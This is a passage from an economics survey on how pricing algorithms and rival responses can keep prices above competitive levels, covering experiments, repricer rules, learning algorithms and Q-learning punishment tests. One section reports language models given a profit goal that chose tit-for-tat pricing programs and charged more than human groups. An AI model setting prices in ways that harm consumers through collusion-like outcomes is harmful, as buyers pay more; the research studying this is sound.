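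In another pricing experiment, however, Horstmann and colleagues found in 2016 that pairs and groups of three colluded less in continuous time than in separate rounds, whether they chose prices or quantities. Fast responses clearly can support cooperation, but the evidence that they reliably raise prices is much weaker. Bayer and Tam registered a further experiment in 2025, *Collusion in continuous-time markets*, on why cooperation is higher in real time. The registration lists 120 to 180 participants and an end date of December 2026.

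A rival's response can also matter when each seller sets a price only once. *Sequential Price Setting* (Heggedal, Helland and Moen, 2023) tested a model in which prices rise to the monopoly level when sellers set them in turn instead of simultaneously. The data strongly supported this prediction, although a noticeable minority of participants set low prices, consistent with another equilibrium of the same game.

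### What participants expect

All this evidence is about what people do, and their beliefs can only be inferred from it. Shafir and Tversky came closer to testing beliefs. They found that people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's choice than when they do. A wish to return kindness can't explain this, because it would have made cooperation most common among participants who knew the other player had cooperated. Only 16 percent of them cooperated, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the other player had defected.

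Reasoning from similarity and translucency can both explain this result. A simpler possible explanation is that people who don't know the other player's choice don't consider the two cases separately, so they miss that defecting gives a higher payoff in each. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't involve prices.

Researchers have asked sellers in laboratory markets to forecast their rivals' prices. The sellers charged more than the best response to their own forecasts, which suggests that they were not just overestimating their rivals' prices. They may have hoped that rivals would raise their prices in later rounds, although kindness or error could produce similar prices in a single round.

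To measure how a seller expects its rival to react to a price cut, a researcher would have to ask the same seller for two forecasts of the rival's price, one if the seller keeps its own price and one if it cuts. A single forecast is not enough. In a one-shot game, a difference between the two forecasts would show that the seller treats its own choice as evidence about its rival's or thinks the rival can detect its intentions. In a repeated game, asking about the next round would show whether the seller expects the rival to match the cut, respond more harshly or not respond at all.

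## Pricing algorithms as commitments to respond

A seller that uses pricing software decides in advance how to respond to a rival's price cut. Many online sellers rent programs called repricers and enter rules such as "match the lowest competing price, but never go below 20". Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, cite a 2017 European Commission inquiry, which found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two-thirds of those used pricing software.

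Makowski objected to conjectures because a rival in a one-shot game has no later move in which to react. Pricing software offers a way around this, since firms can choose their rules once, simultaneously, and the software then carries out the reactions.

### Choosing rules instead of prices

Suppose each firm in the differentiated-goods example installs a rule of the form p_i = k + s·p_j, and the programs adjust prices so quickly that customers pay only the prices at which the two rules agree. A firm considering a different price knows that its rival's price will change by s for each unit change in its own. It therefore makes the same calculation as a firm that conjectures a response of v, with s in place of v, so the common price is 12/(3 − s).

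If both firms install the rule p_i = 2.4 + 0.5p_j, for example, both prices settle at 4.80 and each firm earns 34.56. A firm that switched to a fixed price p would earn p(14.4 − 1.5p), which is highest at p = 4.80, so neither firm can gain by changing its rule. Each firm is now correct to believe that its rival will match half of any price change, because the rival's program does so.

With full matching (s = 1), any common price satisfies both rules, so each program also needs a starting price. If both start at 6 and copy each other's last price, they stay at 6. A firm that starts at 5.90 brings both prices down and earns 35.99 instead of 36.

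In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) analysed this one-shot choice of algorithms. They showed that simple linear rules can support even the joint-profit price, and that the Nash price cannot be an equilibrium if any firm's rule depends on its rival's price. If two firms both installed the best-response line p_i = 3 + p_j/4, they would each charge 4, but either could earn more by fixing its price at 4.29, because the other's program would raise its price in response.

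Pricing rules can also go badly wrong when nobody has checked how they interact. Brown and MacKay mention two booksellers on Amazon who set prices based on each other's. The first charged 0.9983 times the second's price, and the second charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until a book about flies cost nearly $24 million.

### Programs that a rival can read

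Linear rules support every price from 4 to 6, so letting firms choose algorithms, like the folk theorem, does not predict a single price. Salcedo (2016) argued in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* that only high prices remain if firms can read each other's programs and can rarely revise their own.

His simplest example lasts two days. Two firms earn 2 each per day if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other nothing. Firm A installs a program that charges the low price on the first day and copies B's previous price on the second. B reads this program and gets a chance to choose its own. With probability µ, A can revise its program before the second day.

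- If B starts with the low price, it earns 1 on the first day. It earns 1 again on the second day if A's program is unchanged, and at most 3 if A has revised it. The total is at most 2 + 2µ.
- If B starts with the high price, it earns nothing on the first day. If A's program is unchanged, A then charges the high price and B can undercut it for 3. Otherwise B can still earn at least 1, so its total is at least 3 − 2µ.

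B therefore starts at the high price if µ is below 1/4. A then earns at least 3 over the two days, compared with 2 if both firms always charged the low price.

In Salcedo's full model, customers arrive at random and each firm can revise its program only at random times. If customers arrive often and revisions are rare, then once both firms have had a chance to revise, their joint profit is almost certain to be close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium. This is because a firm can install a program that charges a high price for as long as its rival does. At its next revision, the rival reads the program, sees that it will probably stay in place for a long time, and earns more by charging the high price too. In an ordinary repeated game, charging the competitive price forever is always an equilibrium, but here a firm could gain by installing such a program instead.

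The result depends heavily on firms' ability to read each other's programs. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* objects that it requires each algorithm to "decode" the others while they stay unchanged. A seller on Amazon can see a competitor's prices but not its settings. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, add that the main result concerns the limit in which firms almost never revise their programs, a case they consider unrealistic. In every equilibrium of their own model, at least one seller's profit is close to or above a lower bound that approximates the monopoly profit. But their programs have only two internal states, which Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, consider a severe restriction.

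### One firm that responds faster

A firm's response can also be predictable because the firm quickly does what is best for itself. Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sundays. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest retailers made 13 and 34 percent more price changes than usual for the same product over the next 72 hours.

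Suppose one firm in the differentiated-goods example sets its price every Sunday and the other can change its price every day. From Monday on, the daily firm charges its best price against the weekly firm's, 3 + p/4. The weekly firm foresees this. If a share w of the week's sales comes after the response, its best price is

p = 60/(15 − w).

With even sales, w is 6/7, so the weekly firm charges 4.24 and the daily firm 4.06. They earn 32.1 and 33.0, slightly more than the 32 each would earn at the Nash price. As w approaches 1, the prices approach 4.29 and 4.07, those of a price leader and its follower. The result is the same if the second firm installs its best-response line as a program. It has no reason to override the program, which sets the price it would choose anyway.

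As predicted, the slower retailers in Brown and MacKay's data charged more. For the same products, the retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 percent more. But the gap in the example is less than 5 percent, and with this kind of demand it stays at or below about 20 percent even if the goods are nearly identical and the response is instant. Speed therefore probably explains only part of the difference. Shipping costs did not seem to explain the rest, but the retailers may attract different customers. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the market and estimated that differences in technology raised average prices by 5 percent.

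### A fast firm and a short-sighted rival

The daily firm can do better than follow its rivals. In *Collusion and Coercion with Naive Rivals*, Brown and MacKay (2023) consider rivals that ignore future profits, do not condition on past prices, or do not realise that a competitor's price affects them. Trigger strategies normally fail against such firms because the punishment comes in a later period, but a faster firm can punish within the same period.

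Suppose the daily firm charges 6 as long as the weekly firm does, and otherwise switches to its best price. If the weekly firm cuts its price on Sunday, it gets the full benefit only until Monday. Its best cut earns 33.3, compared with 36 if it stays at 6. No cut is profitable if w is at least 0.54, which gives the daily firm a little over three days to respond. The fastest retailers in the allergy-drug data took about two to three days, which is fast enough to meet this condition.

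The fast firm is now the one tempted to undercut. It could charge 4.50 and earn 40.5 while its rival is stuck at 6 until Sunday. It therefore needs a commitment that lasts from one week to the next. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) adds such a commitment to the model, and the table applies the paper's four limiting cases to the differentiated-goods example. Speed means the program responds at once, and lasting commitment means the firm cares about the long run and never revises the program. The rival cares only about profit in the current period.

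| What the program provides | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Lasting commitment | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Speed | 4.07 | 4.29 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Both | 5.79 | 6.37 | 39.3 | 32.1 |

In the last row, the program charges 5.79 if the rival charges 6.37 and switches to its best response otherwise. The rival can earn at most 32.1 against that best response, so it charges 6.37. This is above the joint-profit price, and it sends customers to the firm with the program. Brown and MacKay call the outcome coercive and show that it can be worse for consumers than a cartel. If the program instead matched the rival's price at once, the rival would charge 6 and each firm would earn 36.

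The rival doesn't need to know about the program. Suppose it tries small price changes and keeps those that raise its profit. For each unit it adds to its price, it loses two units of sales if the other firm's price is fixed, but only one if a program immediately matches the increase. Against the program, it therefore keeps raising its price to 6. In Brown and MacKay's simulations with a rival that learns, prices quickly converged to the coercive outcome.

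### High prices with no threat in either program

A regulator who could read the fast firm's program might ban the threat it contains. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked whether banning threats would be enough to keep prices competitive.

They study a seller that uses a no-regret learning rule. Its regret is the extra profit per round it would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rival actually charged. Under a no-regret rule, this regret shrinks towards zero over time, however the rival behaves. The second seller then chooses the policy that earns it the most against this learner. It may ignore the learner's prices and draw its own from the same distribution in every round.

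For example, suppose that neither seller has costs and that one buyer per round will pay up to 100. The second seller draws its price at random, so that the chance of charging more than p is 36.8/p for any p from 36.8 to just under 100. It charges exactly 100 in 36.8 percent of rounds. A learner that charges 50 makes a sale 73.6 percent of the time and earns 36.8 on average. At 99 it sells about half as often and earns the same. Since these prices are equally profitable, a slight change in the odds makes a price just below 100 the best, and the learner settles there. The second seller then makes the sale in the other 63 percent of rounds, at lower prices, and also earns about 36.8 on average. Buyers pay almost 74 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero.

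The second seller earns more by charging 100 often enough to keep the learner's price high than by always charging a little less than the learner. Constant undercutting would win every round, but the learner would adapt and the price would fall. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue whenever the second does at least as well as it would with random prices. The fractions in their proof are small, but their numerical results suggest that buyers pay at least 2/e, or about 74 percent, of the monopoly price.

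Neither seller needs to be making a mistake. Some learning rules satisfy a stricter condition called no swap regret, meaning that the seller could not have done better by replacing every use of one price with another. If the learner uses such a rule, the second seller can choose prices from a fixed distribution that makes the pair of algorithms a Nash equilibrium. But if both sellers use such rules, prices become competitive. Prices also become competitive in the simple Bertrand model with two common learning rules that favour whichever price would have earned the most so far.

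The computer scientist Jason Hartline told Quanta Magazine, in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, that this isn't collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and a single seller must be able to avoid it. He would allow only algorithms with no swap regret. His objection has some merit, because only one seller behaves as it would in tacit collusion. The second seller prices high because it expects the learner to respond to lower prices, but the learner's own price cuts never provoke a response. Buyers pay the high price whether or not this counts as collusion, and a seller with a fixed price distribution has done nothing that looks like a threat.

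### Choosing to learn slowly

A firm can also commit through how fast its pricing program learns. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* by Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), two programs start by charging a high price most of the time and gradually shift towards the low price, because the low price always earns more. Prices eventually become competitive, but the firms earn profits along the way.

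In their example, each firm earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low price. A firm that charges the low price alone earns 9 while the other loses 3. Undercutting a high-price rival therefore gains 1, but matching a low-price rival saves 2. As one program moves towards the low price, the other gains more by following, so it moves faster. If both start with a 90 percent chance of the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91, even though it could choose any higher rate.

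Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under some further conditions both firms choose slow learning in equilibrium. If a firm gained more by undercutting a high-price rival than by matching a low-price one, both firms would want to learn as fast as possible. Slow learning therefore delays the fall in prices only in some markets, and even there it does not prevent it.

### When people choose the rules

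These models assume that firms find profitable rules, and Hillenbrand and colleagues tested whether people do. Each participant designed a pricing program that competed with another participant's for 50 periods. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10, there were no costs, and the cheaper seller sold one unit per period, with ties decided at random. Both programs set a starting price and then took turns changing their prices.

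The participants used a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers. They chose a starting price for their program, one rule for after a sale and another for after losing one. The program could keep its price, set a fixed price, or move relative to its own or its rival's last price. Participants also chose what it would do at the limits of 2 and 10. These options allowed 67,068 distinct strategies, and the researchers calculated the expected profits for all roughly 4.5 billion pairings.

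The game has symmetric equilibria at every price from 2 to 10. A price of 10 is stable if both programs keep their price after making a sale and match the rival's price after losing a sale. Each seller can then expect to earn 250 over the 50 periods. A seller who started at 9 and stayed there would win the first period or two, but would then split the market at 9 and could expect only about 232. Backward reasoning from the last period doesn't undermine this equilibrium, because the programs cannot base their prices on the period number.

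Matching couldn't sustain high prices for identical goods in the repeated game because a firm could make a tiny cut. In the experiment, the smallest cut from 10 is to 9, which costs the firm a tenth of all later revenue if its rival matches. The experiment therefore makes matching look more effective than it would be for sellers who can undercut by a penny.

The final sample had 483 pairs. Each pair played five games, and both partners could revise their programs between games. The researchers gave different pairs different kinds of help, none of which ruled out any strategy.

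| Help on the dashboard | Average price | Share of tit-for-tat programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning, and a chatbot that encouraged profitable strategies | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning, and a menu of three ready-made programs | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning, and a one-click tit-for-tat program with advice to start at 10 | 5.28 | 40.0% |

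The neutral chatbot had no significant effect on prices, and the other four kinds of help all raised them. The last one raised them the most, probably because it told both sellers about the same program and explained that they would earn more if both used it. Higher starting prices and less aggressive rules accounted for most of the differences.

To find out how much depended on both partners receiving the same help, Hillenbrand and colleagues matched first-game programs from every group with programs from participants who had received no help. The warning alone raised the price by 0.33. The one-click program raised it by 0.63, about a third of its effect when both partners had it. So a seller's own rules have some effect even against a rival who received no help, but most of the benefit of the one-click program came from both sellers having been told about it.

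The researchers then gave the task to three language models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, and told each to maximise its own average profit. They ran the last two with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. Two copies of Llama charged less than people who had no help. GLM-5 with reasoning charged more than any group of people. The reasoning models mostly chose tit-for-tat programs with high starting prices.

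Mixing the models reduced prices. The average price was 3.55 over 75 pairs covering every combination, close to the average for unaided people, and 5.20 in the 15 pairs where both models reasoned. The chatbots also ran on Llama, which may be why their advice did so little to raise prices.

### Repricing software in real markets

According to Brown and MacKay, Leon Musolff found that Amazon sellers who use repricers stick to their pricing rules to some degree, and that some of these rules undercut a rival and then jump back to a higher price. The resulting price pattern resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Maskin and Tirole's model. Participants in the experiment rarely built such rules themselves, but when the menu offered one, 30 percent of programs were of this type. Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that cycles appear on Amazon because repricing companies promote them.

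The best-known evidence that software raises prices comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), who studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. According to *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), margins rose 38 percent after adoption. Lamba and Zhuk note that margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had simply found better prices for each station's customers, monopolists' margins should have risen too.

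In markets with two stations, prices rose when both had adopted pricing algorithms, as *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) also reports. Brown and MacKay point out that there was no effect when only one had. A fast station with a slower rival should also have raised prices somewhat, so the evidence better fits two programs responding to each other. But it doesn't show whether the stations had installed matching rules or their programs had learned to punish price cuts.

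A study by Byrne and colleagues provides further evidence that speed matters. After a legal settlement, one petrol retailer could no longer quickly observe and react to its rivals' prices. Brown and MacKay report that the resulting difference in speed raised prices.

### Whether the rule must be visible and hard to change

The usual objection to all these models is that a commitment works only if rivals know about it and the firm can't easily undo it. The settings of repricing software are private, and a seller can change them in minutes.

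Secrecy is a serious problem for Salcedo's model, in which a firm changes its rival's behaviour by letting it read a new program. It matters less in a one-shot choice of algorithms, where a firm only has to anticipate its rival's rule correctly. The experiment suggests that this is hard to do without help. Participants saw only the resulting prices and profits, never each other's programs. Average prices stayed far below 10 in every group, and they were highest where the dashboard pointed both sellers to the same program. Real sellers can learn more by testing how their rivals respond. If a retailer repeatedly cuts the price of one product and its competitor always follows within the hour, the retailer knows most of what it needs to know about the competitor's rule.

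How hard the rule must be to change depends on the response it prescribes. Suppose a rival cuts its price from 6 to 4.50 in the differentiated-goods example. A firm whose program matches the cut earns 33.75. Overriding the program and charging its best price would raise that only to 34.03, so the firm has little reason to do so. But the threat to drop the price to zero is believable only if the firm can't override the program.

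The firm may also be tempted to override its program before the rival acts. If the rival's program matches at once, a surprise cut from 6 gains nothing, so the firm can be free to change its own rule. Coercion requires much more commitment because the rival responds slowly. At prices of 5.79 and 6.37, the fast firm could drop to 4.59 and earn 42.2 instead of 39.3 until the rival can respond.

Brown and MacKay argue that in practice firms leave their pricing rules unchanged for long periods, and quote software companies that tell customers to "set it and forget it". This is evidence of habit, not evidence that firms can't change their rules. But if a manager rarely looks at the settings, a competitor can rely on the program's response almost as much as if the manager couldn't change them.

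## Pricing algorithms that misjudge demand because rivals' prices move too

A pricing program can keep prices high even if it has no rule for responding to rivals. Many programs estimate how a firm's sales depend on its own price, without accounting for rivals' prices, and use that estimate to set the price. In the differentiated-goods example, a firm that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only one unit if the rival's price also rises by 1. If the two prices tend to rise together, a program that doesn't record the rival's price will underestimate the sales the firm would lose by raising its price alone, and will set the price too high.

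### Experiments that coincide

Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, work out where this mistake leads when every seller makes it. Each seller in their model repeats three steps:

1. For a batch of periods, it varies its price slightly around a central price, for example by switching between a low and a high price.
2. It fits a linear demand curve to the data from that batch, using its own sales, its own prices and the prices of any rivals it can observe.
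3. It calculates the price that would maximise its revenue on that curve and moves its central price part or all of the way there.

Over time the batches get longer and the price variations smaller.

Suppose that neither firm in the differentiated-goods example observes the other's price, and each tries its high price half the time and its low price the other half. In 75 percent of periods, both prices are high or both are low. The rival's price is therefore high 75 percent of the time when the firm's own price is high, but only 25 percent of the time when it is low. On average, the rival's price is 0.5 higher for each increase of 1 in the firm's price. The program therefore estimates that the firm loses 1.5 units of sales for each unit increase in its price, when the true figure is 2.

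If both firms start at the Nash price of 4, each sells 8 units, and the program fits the curve 14 − 1.5p. Revenue on that curve is highest at about 4.67. Once both firms charge that price, the program uses the next batch to recommend 4.78, and its recommendations settle at 4.80. Two firms would also choose 4.80 if each expected the other to follow half of any price change (v = 0.5).

Light and Wang prove that this happens quite generally. When sellers see only their own prices, each seller in effect acts on a conjecture v equal to the covariance between its experiments and its rival's, divided by the variance of its own.

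| Share of periods in which the experiments coincide | v | Estimated loss of sales per unit of price | Final price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.43 | 29.4 |
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.80 | 34.6 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.71 | 35.9 |

If the experiments always coincided, v would be 1 and the corresponding price would be 6, the joint-profit price. The proof of convergence doesn't cover that case, because it requires a seller's own price to matter enough compared with its rivals' prices, which in this example means v below 1.

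Daughety complained that models with conjectures never explain where the conjecture comes from. Here it comes from a statistical error. The pricing program treats a correlation between its own price and the rival's as if changing its own price caused the rival's to change. The seller need not believe anything about its rival or even know that the rival exists.

How often real price experiments coincide is an open question. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, so sellers tend to change prices in batches. One software company may also update many clients' prices together. They cite Musolff's finding that repricing programs on Amazon often reset prices at night. But if two programs change prices at midnight and choose them independently, v is still zero. For v to be positive, they must tend to choose the high price on the same nights, and Light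 and Wang have no measurements of that.

### When the bias disappears or turns negative

The bias vanishes if each seller includes all its rivals' prices in its estimate. It also vanishes if the experiments of the rivals it can't observe are unrelated to the price changes it does observe. In both cases prices converge to the Nash price. (Observing a rival's price doesn't help if the two prices always move in step, because the data then can't separate their effects.)

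Prices end up below the Nash level when v is negative. This happens if one firm's price tends to be low when the other's is high, as in the first row of the table. Light and Wang also construct a less obvious case, in which three small sellers track a large seller's price but not each other's. All the sellers' experiments are positively correlated, at 0.1 between any two small sellers and about 0.45 between each small seller and the large one. The small sellers' shared link to the large one would alone produce a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them. Because the correlation is only 0.1, their prices move in opposite directions once the estimate accounts for the large seller's price, and v between them is −1/8. Better information therefore doesn't always bring prices steadily closer to the Nash level.

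A firm may not gain by correcting its estimate. Suppose both firms charge 4.80 and one of them starts to record its rival's price. It cuts its price to 4.20 and at first earns 35.28 instead of 34.56. But the rival's sales then fall, and its program lowers its price in response. The first firm ends up charging about 4.15 and the rival about 4.62. The first firm now earns 34.51, slightly less than the original 34.56. In Light and Wang's own examples, when a seller begins to observe its rival, its revenue falls from 882 to 826 in one market and rises from 389.4 to 390.6 in another.

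### Wrong models that the data don't contradict

A firm that does track its rival can still misjudge how the rival responds. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, use a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm chooses its best price given its model of the rival, and the model correctly predicts what the rival charges at that price. The model may be wrong about how the rival would respond to prices the firm never tries.

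For example, suppose each firm in the differentiated-goods example believes that the other will always match its price. Both charge 6, and neither sees anything that contradicts its belief. If each firm instead believes that its rival will charge 4 whatever happens, both charge 4, and each again sees the price it expected. The same is true if each believes that its rival follows the rule 2.4 + 0.5p, where p is the firm's own price, because both then charge 4.80. These are the prices that conjectures produce, with the added requirement that each firm correctly predicts its rival's actual price.

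Firms can detect the error by making small random changes to their prices. If each firm varies its price independently, it should find that its rival's price doesn't move with its own. Cho and Williams prove that when firms give equal weight to all past observations, the estimated response of a rival's price shrinks to zero and the price converges to the Nash price.

But firms that expect conditions to change give more weight to recent data, and then prices don't stay at the Nash level. In the simulations, each new observation gets a weight of 1 percent, and the weight on older ones gradually declines. Occasionally the two firms' random price changes line up briefly. Each firm then estimates that its rival follows it a little, so each raises its price. Because both prices have risen together, the firms next estimate a stronger response, and within a few periods both prices are close to the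 level that maximizes joint profit. Once prices stop rising, the independent random changes begin to dominate the data again, and the estimated response weakens. Eventually one firm cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and both prices drift back to the Nash level until the next episode.

The Nash price in these simulations is about 0.77 and the joint-profit price is about 1.67. Firms earn an average of 0.680 per period, a little over a third of the way from the 0.591 they would earn at the Nash price to what they would earn at the joint-profit price. Cho and Williams also let each firm choose between a model in which the rival responds and one in which the rival's price is constant, with more weight on whichever has earned more. Firms come to favor the model in which the rival responds, even though it is wrong, because the episodes are profitable.

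An outsider would see prices rise together, stay high and then collapse, much as in Green and Porter's theory of price wars. But these firms care only about current profit and don't plan to punish rivals. Cho and Williams therefore conclude that a joint price rise alone can't prove collusion. Their mechanism requires firms to keep giving old observations less weight than new ones. As the weight on new observations shrinks, the time between episodes grows exponentially.

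### Correlation that arises without correlated experiments

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that prices can stay high even if firms experiment independently and use all their past data. In the paper's model, each firm first tries random prices for a while. It then repeatedly fits a demand curve to its whole history of prices and sales, ignoring its rivals' prices, and charges the most profitable price on that curve.

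Suppose both firms in the differentiated-goods example first try prices around 3. These early prices are independent, so each firm's first estimate is accurate, and each firm moves to 3.75, the best response to 3. Because they move together, their price histories become correlated. The next fitted curve then understates how sensitive customers are to price, so both firms set prices above the best response, which strengthens the correlation further. If the early prices varied only slightly and the firms continue long enough, the price approaches 6.

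If the firms instead start around 5, the first recommended price is 4.25. Both prices then fall together, which also makes them correlated. Once the correlation reaches 0.6, the recommended price is 5 again, so the firms stay close to where they started. In general, firms that start at the same price between the Nash and joint-profit levels stay there, and firms that start below the Nash price end up at the joint-profit price.

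Firms that start from different prices also end up above the Nash price if they all start above their best responses to one another's prices, or all start below them. Starting prices of 5 and 4.5 meet this condition, because the best responses are about 4.13 and 4.25, but starting prices of 5.5 and 3.5 don't. With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting prices meet the condition.

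Chance also affects where prices settle. One set of simulations by Baek and colleagues uses the differentiated-goods example with every price divided by six. When both firms started at the equivalent of 3.96, just below the Nash price, about a quarter of 2,500 runs stayed near that price, and most of the others ended close to the joint-profit price.

This seems to contradict Light and Wang, whose sellers reach the Nash price if they experiment independently. The results differ because Light and Wang's sellers never stop experimenting and estimate demand from the latest batch alone, so their estimates don't use the movement of their central prices between batches. In Baek and colleagues' model, the program learns mostly from that movement. More random variation at the start weakens the effect because each firm then has price changes that its rivals don't share.

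Baek and colleagues simulated apartment rentals in Boston to test whether the effect persists in a more realistic market. They used demand estimates by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim and treated 801 representative rentals as separate firms. The firms set random rents for 50 periods and then followed their programs for 450. The median final rent was above the Nash level for most starting points, and the increase was smallest when the early rents were close to that level. Much of the increase came quickly, with rents already elevated after five periods of following the programs.

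The simulation suggests that the effect doesn't depend on two identical firms or linear demand. Baek and colleagues chose the rentals' costs so that the observed rents would be the Nash rents, and then asked what would happen if landlords adopted these programs. The simulation is therefore not evidence that Boston's landlords charge too much.

### Simple learners that reach the Nash price

Other programs don't estimate demand. A bandit algorithm tries different prices, records the profit from each and gradually favours the profitable ones. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, prove that mean-based bandit algorithms reach the Nash price or one very close to it. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses a price that would have earned clearly less on average than another against the rivals' actual prices.

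The differentiated-goods example shows why this leads to a price of 4. Suppose prices can range from 0 to 6. Whatever the rival charges, a firm's best price is between 3 and 4.50, so 4.50 always earns more than any higher price, and 3 always earns more than any lower one. Both firms' algorithms eventually stop charging prices outside that range. Against a rival between 3 and 4.50, the best price is between 3.75 and about 4.13, so the range keeps shrinking towards 4. The algorithm compares all prices against the same history, so a rival's price movements can't make a high price look good.

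The proof covers identical goods and linear demand, with equally placed sellers who choose from a list of prices. In experiments, Bichler and colleagues found that several common bandit algorithms outside this class also reached the Nash price. The exception was UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit and kept prices high when every seller ran the same version. UCB doesn't randomise, so two copies that see similar profits will try the same prices in the same order. In the example, each firm would then see only the profit it earns when both charge the same price, and that profit is highest at 6. This is the most extreme case of coinciding experiments. The problem disappeared when sellers used different algorithms, and the published version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that it also faded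 as the number of sellers grew.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that fears about these algorithms are overrated. That is a fair reading if every seller uses a bandit algorithm, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that a seller with a different policy can keep a learner's price high. The result is also little evidence about programs that fit a demand curve without using rivals' prices. Baek and colleagues think many firms use such programs, while Bichler and colleagues consider bandit algorithms the realistic case. Neither group measured how common either type is.

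### Whether it is collusion

Harrington defines collusion as using strategies that reward a firm for keeping to a high price and punish it for departing from it. None of these firms colludes by that definition. In Light and Wang's model, a manager who understood the bias could lower the firm's central price from 4.80 to 4.50, continue the experiments as before, and earn 34.71 instead of 34.56 even after the rival's program had fully adjusted. The price stays at 4.80 only because both programs underestimate the gain from a cut, and not because of any threat of punishment.

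Cho and Williams's firms are harder to classify. During an episode, each firm's model predicts that its rival will match its price, which keeps the firm from cutting. If an expected response is enough for tacit collusion, these firms collude by mistake. But the rival does not intend to match, and this eventually becomes clear from the firm's own data.

Ibrahim Abada and colleagues argue that supra-competitive prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning process produced them. That is a good reason for regulators to care about such prices, but the right remedy still depends on the cause. Banning threats would not lower prices that are high because algorithms misjudge demand. Requiring sellers to randomise their price experiments independently would lower the price in Light and Wang's example from 4.80 to 4.

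The answer also changes if someone arranges the correlation. A software company could give competing clients the same schedule of high and low prices, knowing that their demand estimates would then lead them to charge more. The high prices would be planned, even though each client's program would have no more information about its rivals than before.

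## Whether learning algorithms and language models punish a price cut

A pricing program can also learn how to respond to rivals without anyone writing the rule. Two such programs may keep prices high because each would punish a cut by the other, or only because both have inaccurate estimates of demand. As long as neither cuts its price, an observer can't tell which explanation is right. Researchers therefore force one program to cut its price and watch how the other responds.

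Most of these experiments use the same market. Two firms sell slightly different products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each of 100 potential customers buys from one of them or from neither. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100·e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units. The Nash price is 1.473, at which each firm earns 22.3, and the joint-profit price is 1.925, at which each earns 33.7.

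### Q-learning and the forced price cut

A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, one for each price it could charge in each situation. Each number estimates the profit that will follow from that price, now and later. In the best-known experiment, the situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 numbers to learn. The program usually charges the price with the highest number, but sometimes tries one at random, and does so less and less often as time passes. After each period it corrects the number it used:

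new estimate = old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation − old estimate).

The discount factor of 0.95 allows the program to learn that low-profit periods follow a price cut, if they do.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported that pairs of Q-learners in this market reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. After training, the researchers forced one learner to cut its price for one period, and the other cut its price in response.

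Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment in 100 simulated markets. The average price was about 1.80. After one Q-learner was forced to cut its price, its rival responded more harshly than by matching the cut, lowering its own price by 1.3 times as much in the next period. The Q-learner that had cut lost money overall. A rival that maximised only its current profit would have lowered its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the cut.

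The programs took 2.5 million periods to learn, which is about 285 years for a firm that changes its price every hour. The result therefore matters mainly as evidence of what such programs can learn.

### Whether punishment explains the Q-learners' prices

Several economists doubt that learning algorithms keep prices high by punishing price cuts. A program that explores less over time may stay at a high price because it stopped trying lower prices before learning that they were more profitable. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues called this "collusion by mistake" in 2024. Karsten Hansen and colleagues, and Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, have also traced prices above the competitive level to the way the programs learn.

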